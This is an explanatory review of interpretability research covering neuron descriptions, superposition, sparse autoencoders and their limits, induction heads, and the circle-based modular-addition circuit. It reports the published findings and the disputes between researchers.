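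The descriptions scored 0.56 on a combined measure that runs from 0 to 1, while descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0. But within this top group, the explanation score did not predict how well a description did on the combined measure. The correlation between the two was −0.1, so a description with an explanation score of 0.95 was no more reliable than one with a score of 0.81.

Huang's team counted any activation above zero as a response. This standard is strict because a description is penalized for missing faint activations, which may hardly affect the model. Whether faint activations matter became one of the main disputes in 2026.

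Their other test checked whether the model uses a neuron for the concept in its description, since a neuron might activate on years without the model relying on it for anything to do with years. The team set up tasks that depend on the concept, such as completing "The year after 2023 is", and replaced the neuron's activation with its activation from a run with a different year. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions implied.

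This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the descriptions to guide edits to a model, but it is weaker evidence that the descriptions are wrong. If a few dozen neurons together represent a year, replacing one of them will have very little effect, however good its description is.

### The return to neurons in 2026

Looking back from 2026, Shone and Dunlap list the OpenAI and BERT results among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons and built tools such as sparse autoencoders. The first signs of a return to neurons came before the essay that made it famous. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, roughly meaning that researchers need no more neurons than autoencoder features to account for a piece of behaviour. If so, sparse autoencoders lose one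 of their main advantages.

Cammarata, who came up with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, was revising his own work in his October essay. He writes that the 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable "by our most generous measure". That would be some 5,200 neurons, about three times as many as scored 0.8, so the measure must have been looser than that cut-off. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

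A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In the simplest kind of neuron, a negative total becomes zero, so only positive activations need explaining. Neurons in most current models compute two numbers from the residual stream, a gate and a second value, and multiply them. The gate controls whether the neuron is active, and the product can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats the two poles as separate things to explain.

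Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and explains in a long note how the 90% depends on the rules for counting. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. Another responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Auditors find more extra topics as they look at weaker activations, though Cammarata says these are mostly related. The tool itself produced some apparent exceptions. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

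Cammarata attributes much of what remains to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic. Cammarata would say that it has one function with an offshoot, and that its history explains why the two ended up together. This distinction is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the auditor's judgment, because people with enough imagination can connect almost any two topics.

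This problem affects the companion paper less, because its tests depend less on anyone's judgment of what belongs together. Tigges and colleagues studied a different Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations each time the model ran. The loss, a measure of how far off the model's predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They concluded that a neuron has most of its influence when it activates strongly, in about the top or bottom 3% of its range.

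The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by the role they played. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others. Some were polysemantic, including a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role related to tornadoes.

Finally they had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description, which they tested in several ways:

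- Given the description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The team switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then fed in activations that the judge had simulated from the description. On strong activations this recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
- From the description alone, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

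The middle test is an advance on 2023. OpenAI's score treated all activations as equally worth predicting, while this one gives credit for predicting those the model depends on. It also partly answers Huang's objection about cause. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text makes an easy comparison. The description "days of the week" would easily pass this test even for a neuron that ignores Thursdays. Sentences written to fit the description, like those Huang's team used, would make the test harder.

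Shone and Dunlap, who judged neurons by their output, give the example of a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that activates on two unrelated prompts and in both cases pushes the model towards the word "John". One prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and the other asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic. An automated description of when it activates, of the kind researchers had relied on for years, did not mention John.

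Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, so researchers may not need a separate dictionary for each one. When they studied how models recall facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to that fact. This fits well with the null result of 2023. If recalling a fact normally depends on many neurons, Huang's team should have expected little effect from patching one at a time, even where the description was right.

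Their finding that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of cases describes a share of cases, not of neurons. A neuron can respond to any number of different inputs, but it always adds the same pattern of numbers, scaled up or down or with the sign reversed, so counting concepts by output was likely to make neurons look tidier than counting by input. A reader might also doubt that a hacking tool and an evangelist are one concept just because they share a name.

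### Objections to the new results

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post*, the news report that collected reactions to Cammarata's essay, says that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. It also quotes three researchers who disagreed. Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of Huang's co-authors in 2023, said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

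All three were responding to the essay in October, before the technical paper came out. Potts's objection is somewhat weaker now, because there are controlled tests with quantitative results. Hilton's objection doesn't depend on how good the evidence about single neurons is. People could correctly label nine out of ten neurons in a model and still understand almost nothing about how those neurons combine to write a computer program or plan a deception. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

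In a more detailed response, Stefan Heimersheim, who helped to solve one of Casper's puzzles, accepted that many neurons researchers had called polysemantic may have a single meaning, and thought this an important contribution. But he worried that the strongest examples give only "a plausible but incomplete story", and he was not convinced by the essay's account of a neuron for Christmas. He also expects models to spread their computation across neurons, because they seem to perform more independent operations, such as looking up facts, than they have neurons. He therefore still considers superposition more likely than not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between, expecting superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

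Others questioned the choice of text, which had caused the problem with BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents the Goodfire results came from. Researchers study a model's internals to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that hold up on ordinary text may not help where they matter most. The post suggests trying gibberish, prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and puzzles whose rules the model has to work out on the spot. Goodfire's use of 10 billion tokens makes a BERT-style illusion less likely, but even that much text may include few such examples.

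*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the broadest check so far of the claim that only a few activations matter. It pointed out that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model, and measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (weights). For each model, it found the smallest share of neurons that had to be kept on each token to stop loss from rising more than 2.9%, the limit Goodfire used.

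That share falls as models get bigger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it goes from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number that it needs goes up steeply. The same happened in all four families of ordinary ("dense") models, which use every neuron for every token:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
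|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if every one of these neurons had a clear and correct description, a full account of how the largest Gemma model chose a single word would still require putting together about 286,000 descriptions. An account of one behaviour can be much smaller, and inneratom-ai credits earlier work with showing that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. Still, the figures make it unlikely that labelling neurons was ever the only obstacle.

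The study also redid the neuron count for Goodfire's own model. For each token, the router's chosen experts have 4,096 neurons between them, and Tigges's team had switched off all but the 320 that activated most strongly (7.8%). But it had left untouched another expert, which processes every token. Including that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. This corrects the original result more than it refutes it, since 12% is still a small minority.

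Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because of the router. They responded to a narrow range of tokens when measured only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens. Some of the selectivity therefore comes from the sorting and would appear even without the router. The study does not yet include this check on the model that Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

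None of this tests the 90% figure, because a neuron can be one of very many and still have one main function. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check the figure.

### New models, better tools or a lower bar

The models, the tools and the standard for "explained" all changed between the 1.7% and 90% measurements, so the difference doesn't mean that neurons have become fifty times easier to understand.

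The best evidence that the model affects how interpretable its neurons are comes from image models. When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He has since trained versions of the same size, on the same data, with design improvements that other researchers later introduced to help deep layers learn. He now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The OpenAI team also saw a hint of this in 2023, when they got better explanation scores by training language models with different activation functions, the simple rule that a neuron applies to its total. GPT-2 XL's neurons may simply have been harder to interpret than Qwen3's. The larger size of today's models is unlikely to explain the difference, because OpenAI's scores got worse as models grew, while Cammarata reports similar results in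 models with trillions of parameters.

The tools have clearly improved. In 2023, GPT-4 was given five short excerpts and wrote a sentence about them. Tigges's agents could form a hypothesis, test it on new text and revise it, which is much closer to what a human researcher would do. A better prompt alone raised GPT-3.5 to GPT-4's level, so three years of progress in AI have probably made a difference here too.

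The standard for explaining a neuron in words has mostly become easier to meet. Cammarata judges a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron that does one job when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles. The old method would have counted it as one muddled neuron. He also allows offshoots related to the main job. Cammarata and Tigges's team focus on strong activations, while Huang's team counted anything above zero. The standard is harder in one respect, because a description must now predict activations well enough to repair the model's output, which OpenAI's headline score did not require.

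Researchers could separate these causes by running the 2026 tools on GPT-2 XL and the 2023 method on Qwen3. If the 2026 tools found that most of GPT-2 XL's neurons also have one main function, then those neurons could always have been explained, and the 2023 method was too weak to do it. If the tools failed on GPT-2 XL but succeeded on Qwen3, the improvement would be mostly due to the design of newer models. It would also help to repeat Huang's test on the new descriptions, with the same rule for what counts as a response.

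The matter is disputed, but present evidence on balance favours Cammarata on the narrower claim that when a neuron in a current language model activates strongly, people can usually say why. The 2023 results looked so bad partly because the explainer was weak.

The case for ignoring weak activations is less secure. It rests largely on the finding that removing them raises loss only slightly, but loss is an average over a lot of text. A model that behaved normally on 99.9% of inputs and very differently on the rest could have almost the same loss as one that always behaved normally. For some purposes this hardly matters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text and steer models without fully explaining any of them. But guaranteeing that a model is safe would require accounting for every neuron that, like the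 one for Colorado, has a second role that rarely appears.

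## Do networks hold more concepts than neurons, and can the concepts be separated?

In 2020 the case for superposition rested on a single circuit, in which a car feature seemed to be spread over dog neurons. Nobody had shown that training would make a network store features this way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that it can in very small networks, if the features are rare enough. A year later two teams used sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features in real language models, and much of the field then built on their method. The features they found were usually easier to understand than the models' neurons. But every set of features leaves out part of what the model computes, and training a larger autoencoder produces a different set.

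### A network small enough to check

It is hard to test a real network for superposition because nobody has a list of its features. Elhage and colleagues got round this by inventing the features themselves. Each input to their toy network is a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list into a shorter one and then rebuild the original:

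x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features and x′ is the network's reconstruction of it. W is a table of weights that turns x into the shorter list, and each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, reads the features back by measuring how far the shorter list points in each direction. The bias b adds a fixed amount to each reading. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, as the simplest neurons do. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ as close as possible to x, with errors on important features counting for more.

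Suppose a network has only two numbers with which to represent five features. If the features are nearly always present, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. If all five are equally important and each is present only 5% of the time, it represents all of them, in directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart. If feature 1 is present at full strength and every direction has length 1, the reading for each feature is the cosine of its angle from feature 1:

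| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from feature 1 | 0° | 72° | 144° | 144° | 72° |
| Reading | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | −1.12 | −1.12 | 0 |
| After the ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two neighbours interfere by 0.31, which the bias removes. The other two features interfere negatively, and the ReLU cuts this off at no cost. The bias has also pulled the correct reading down to 0.69, but the network can make up for that by lengthening its directions. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of about −0.45, feature 1 comes out at exactly 1 and the others at 0. (This is exact only at full strength. A feature with a value of 0.5 would come out at 0.28, which is presumably why the trained networks used only a slight negative bias and put up with some interference.)

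Without the ReLU, every false reading counts as an error, and the team showed that the network then never does better by storing more features than it has numbers.

Even with the ReLU, the scheme can fail when two features are present at once. With the directions and bias from the table, if features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, each gets a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the bias and the ReLU, the output is positive for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for the two features that are present.

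This is why the rarity of features matters. If each of the five is present 5% of the time, two or more coincide in only 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is present half the time. Representing an extra feature helps whenever that feature appears, and does harm mostly when features coincide. Many concepts in language are very rare, so a language model could gain a lot from representing extra features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about some people, including several of the team, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

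The toy model proves that ordinary training can produce superposition and gives a reason why. It can't show how much superposition a real network has, because the team built it on the assumption that the input consists of many rare, separate features. They said it was very unclear which results would carry over to real networks, and they were least confident that the neat geometry would.

The toy model's two stored numbers don't pass through a ReLU of their own, so they resemble a transformer's residual stream more than a layer of neurons. In another version, with ten features and five neurons, the team did put a ReLU there. As the features became rarer, neurons that had stood for one feature came to stand for several. So the toy model allows superposition in both places, while the 2026 case against it mainly concerns neurons.

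Elhage and colleagues made one prediction about real models, which was that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition because they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. In his audits, Cammarata found mixture-of-experts and dense models roughly similar. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because he counted the jobs each neuron does and didn't measure overlap directly.

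### From the toy to a method

If superposition is real, researchers can either build networks without it or find the feature directions in an ordinary network after training. Anthropic tried both, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why the company gave up on the first. It trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, but many neurons still had several meanings.

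They illustrate this with a network that has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron switches on for one context, the network gets that word right and guesses among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for two contexts, the network always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings, even though no features overlap. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not proof of superposition.

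That left the search for directions in ordinary networks. Imagine that someone has the pairs of numbers stored by the pentagon network but doesn't know there are five features. Plotted on paper, most of the pairs would lie along five rays, and the rays are the features. A sparse autoencoder looks for such rays in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where nobody can see them. It works like this:

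1. Researchers run text through a model and save the activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Each activation is a list of numbers, x.
2. The encoder multiplies x by its weights, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero: f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ). This gives one number for each feature in the autoencoder's "dictionary", which usually has more features than x has numbers.
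3. The decoder has a fixed direction d for each feature. It multiplies each direction by that feature's activation and adds up the results: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the following loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features. Researchers choose α, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

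To see why the penalty helps, take the activation (0.31, 0.95), which is feature 2 of the pentagon at full strength. A dictionary with one horizontal and one vertical direction can rebuild it perfectly, with activations of 0.31 and 0.95, for a total of 1.26. A dictionary that contains feature 2's own direction can also rebuild it perfectly, with a single activation of 1. The second has the lower penalty. Over millions of activations, this pulls the dictionary towards directions that explain each activation with few features. (Researchers fix the length of the directions, since otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.)

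The procedure finds features without using their meaning, so people or other AI models have to look at what activates each feature and describe it afterwards. Researchers also have to choose the number of features in advance. Stronger methods exist for the same problem, but Bricken and colleagues deliberately used a weak one, partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model could not extract from its own activations.

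### The two experiments of 2023

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) reported results from two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 numbers per token. In the main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many features as the residual stream has numbers, or 1,024 features for the smaller model.

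The team rated the features with OpenAI's automated method rather than by hand, using GPT-4 to write the descriptions and GPT-3.5 to simulate the activations. By this measure, the features were much easier to explain than the individual numbers of the residual stream, random directions, or directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last one.

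The scores were still modest. The team listed the first five features of one dictionary without selecting them, and their scores were 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring feature responded to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names.

The team also tested whether the features affect what the model does. Given a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should answer "Bob". The researchers ran the model on a version with a different name in place of Bob's and copied feature activations from that run into the original run. To move the model's predictions towards the new name, they needed to change fewer features than principal components, a standard statistical alternative. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. In a smaller test, they removed a feature for apostrophes, which mainly lowered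 the score of "s", the letter that follows the apostrophe in "let's".

In October, Bricken and colleagues published results from an even simpler model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations of those neurons. The resulting dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they mostly analyzed one with 4,096.

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored 162 features and neurons by hand, without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation, not just the top. He scored each part of the range separately, 412 parts across all the features and neurons, on a scale that ran to 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

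This is a very large difference, but one member of the team did all the rating, and the model's neurons may be unusually hard to interpret. Automated tests found a smaller difference in the same direction. Claude was given a description of a feature and had to distinguish words that the feature made more likely from random words. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

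The clearest case was a feature for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers ablated the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held it at its highest value, the model generated text that fitted their interpretation. No neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers say they chose this feature because it was easy to analyse.

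Features might still reflect patterns in the text and not anything the model had learned. To check this, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. They could interpret only the features for single tokens. However, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a comparison in which trained and randomised models got similar average interpretability scores in several settings. A high automated score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Ablation gives better evidence, because it tests how features affect what the model does next, which the autoencoder's training doesn't include.

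Bricken's team became more confident that some version of the superposition hypothesis was true. The experiments fit the hypothesis, but they are not a strong test of it. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer features than there are numbers in the residual stream scored about as well as larger ones. Features can therefore be easier to explain than the original numbers even when the dictionary does not assume there are more features than numbers.

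### What the features leave out

Both teams measured how much of the model their features missed by replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at one layer of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so the replacement made the model's predictions much less certain.

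Bricken and colleagues reported a more encouraging result, with 4,096 features recovering 79% of the benefit of the layer of neurons. This means that replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction did 21% as much damage as removing them altogether. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They warned readers not to rely on these numbers, because each further gain would probably take more features than the last.

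They now expected much of the field's agenda to depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem". For one layer of 10,000 neurons, they estimated that an autoencoder with 100 times as many features as neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the model it was meant to explain.

The AI companies scaled up the method anyway. In May 2024 Anthropic reported many interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, some of which seemed relevant to safety. OpenAI followed in June with a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. This settled one doubt, because the method still found understandable features in models far larger than Pythia.

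It did not close the gap between the reconstructions and the real activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that the usual way of reporting this gap understated it. Models improve quickly early in training and very slowly later on, so a small rise in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training. For example, the rise in perplexity from 25 to 40 increases the loss by only 15%, from 3.2 to 3.7. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a model's residual stream usually made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing features through several layers requires several autoencoders at once, which may make the damage worse.

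Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders, basically agreed in a reply. He added that comparing the damage with that from removing activations altogether "gives misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda also thought Bushnaq was right, but said converting a loss into computing power is hard to do well. He guessed that the autoencoders could still be useful.

Researchers can avoid some of the damage by adding a feature's direction to the real activation, or subtracting it, and leaving the rest unchanged, including the reconstruction error. Cunningham's team did this in the test with Alice and Bob. It is a fair way to test one feature, but the error then passes through the model unexplained.

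Some of the error comes from the sparsity penalty itself. Suppose a feature's true value is 1 and α is 0.1. Training the autoencoder minimizes (1 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 0.95, so the feature's estimated value is slightly too low. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe several designs meant to avoid this. One, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each activation.

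But researchers then have to choose how many features to keep at a time. In a synthetic test with 128 known features, TopK recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 at a time and only 23.4% when it kept 50. In a real model the true features aren't known, so nobody can tell directly which setting is right.

### Features that split and features with holes

A more basic problem is that the list of features depends on the size of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three. One responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third seemed to respond when the data contained ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had even more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics.

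The team calls this feature splitting, and it isn't necessarily a fault. A coarse set of features and a detailed one can both be accurate. The model also turned out to distinguish between kinds of base64, which nobody on the team had expected. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of features and that smaller dictionaries summarise it. If so, it matters less how many features researchers ask for, but they can't learn much about how many concepts a model has by counting its features.

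In absorption, a broad feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Suppose a model represents "city" and "Paris" as separate directions at right angles, and both are present at a strength of 1 when it reads the word "Paris". An autoencoder that activates both features has a total activation of 2. If its "Paris" feature tilts to cover "city" as well, that feature alone can reconstruct the model's activation at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, but the "city" feature no longer activates on "Paris".

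Anyone reading the dictionary would see a feature that responds to London, Tokyo and Lima, would naturally label it "city", and might not find out that it doesn't respond to Paris. This matters for monitoring because a feature that seems to detect deception could stay inactive for a kind of deception that has its own feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that researchers can't assume information is absent just because a feature is inactive. A bigger dictionary wouldn't solve this, since it would contain more specialised features to absorb cases like Paris.

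Features also vary between training runs. Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of their model from a different random starting point, with its own autoencoder, and looked for the closest match to each feature. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its match was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons, and the Arabic feature had a match at 0.91. This is good evidence that many features are not accidents. But half the features had no match above 0.72, and the comparison doesn't show whether the differences came from the models or the autoencoders. A feature that appears in every run could still be mislabeled.

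The features may also be less specific to single concepts than they look. *Towards Monosemanticity* found that they fitted their descriptions less well at low activations, which is also the range researchers now argue about for neurons. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in sparse autoencoder features.

### Is there a list to find?

Some of these faults may come from assuming that a model's concepts form a list. The pentagon network had exactly five features because its designers put them there. Cunningham and colleagues found that accuracy fell smoothly as they made their dictionaries sparser, with no point that stood out as the natural setting. They took this as some evidence that there isn't one correct way to divide up the activations.

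Some concepts are continuous. If a model stored the time of day as a position on a circle, an autoencoder with room for twelve features might divide the circle into twelve parts, and one with room for a thousand might divide it into a thousand. The number of parts would reflect the autoencoder's size rather than anything about the model. Researchers call such shapes manifolds, and Bricken and colleagues suggested that they might be one reason features keep splitting. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), from Goodfire, examines what this means for larger dictionaries. A month later Anthropic described manifolds that a language model uses in a counting task. Newer kinds of autoencoder are designed to find groups of directions or hierarchies of features, but researchers have to decide in advance which shapes to look for.

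Even a perfect list of features would not explain how they connect. In the pentagon, the weights linking one feature to another include 0.31 and −0.81, although the features are unrelated. These weights are side effects of storing five features in two dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call them interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, as opposed to how it produced one particular answer. On a single input most features are inactive, so most of the false connections don't matter. To explain the whole model, researchers would have to separate the real connections from the false ones.

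By the end of 2026, researchers no longer treated sparse autoencoders as the obvious way to decompose a model. Arora and colleagues had found that a model's own neurons can account for its behaviour about as sparsely as autoencoder features can, and Lindsey had announced that Anthropic's team was moving away from full decomposition. Sparse autoencoders are still in use, though. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool and presented a version that works with averages over a whole conversational turn.

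Anthropic has also tried interpreting activations without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary English, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The pair is rewarded for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Researchers don't have to choose the number of features or label each one, and a sentence can express a relation between concepts that a list of active features would miss. But training rewards descriptions that help the second copy, whether or not they are true. The team found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but still checked its main findings with other methods.

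## Can the steps behind a model's behaviour be worked out?

By the end of 2023, researchers had described several circuits, from a pair of attention heads that copy repeated text to part of the mechanism a 70-billion-parameter model uses to answer multiple-choice questions. The explanations were less complete for larger models and harder tasks. Researchers also found that some of their usual tests could make a wrong explanation look right.

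### Completing a repeated pattern

An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely to come next. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer toy transformers.

Suppose a model reads "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", with "Durs" and "ley" as separate tokens. Two heads in different layers work together:

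1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The residual stream of "ley" now records that "Durs" came before it.
2. At the second "Durs", the induction head searches for an earlier token that came after "Durs". It finds "ley", attends to it and raises its score as the next token.

This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the model can't simply be repeating memorised phrases. The mechanism needs two heads in sequence, so ordinary one-layer transformers don't form induction heads.

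Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In dozens of models this gap grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same short period. (A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.) One-layer models showed neither change.

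The timing alone could not show that one caused the other, so the team intervened. They changed the transformer's design so that a head could search by the previous token without help from an earlier layer, and one-layer models then learned from context too. The team also ablated induction heads in small models, which greatly reduced in-context learning. In small models without neurons, nearly all in-context learning seemed to come from these heads.

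"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its largest models, and its few snapshots of their training make it hard to tell exactly when anything changed. It rates the evidence from these models as medium and correlational. It also raises the possibility that the change simply happens when a model learns to combine its layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once.

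Later work has filled part of this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated every induction head in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and gave them made-up token sequences to predict. The two smaller models did no better than chance. The largest did much worse than before but still beat chance, and ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence, though one would expect pattern-copying heads to matter most on made-up sequences.

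Researchers now also have some theory of how the heads arise. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a modified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of these account for the induction head. The time the induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

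### Adding numbers on a circle

The small network that used waves to do clock arithmetic is the most thoroughly explained of all. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training. They found that it places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotating. With w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it works like this:

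1. The network turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and use a similar formula for the sine. The result is the point reached by turning through both angles.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).
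4. The network adds up the results for five values of k, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The total is the score of c.

The right answer gets the highest score because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is k(a + b − c)/113 of a turn. If c is right, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns for every k and the five cosines add up to 5. If c is wrong, a + b − c is not a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, k(a + b − c) isn't a multiple either, so every cosine is below 1.

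A single value of k would therefore be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny, since the best wrong answers would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. With all five waves at equal strength, no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6, because the waves line up at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

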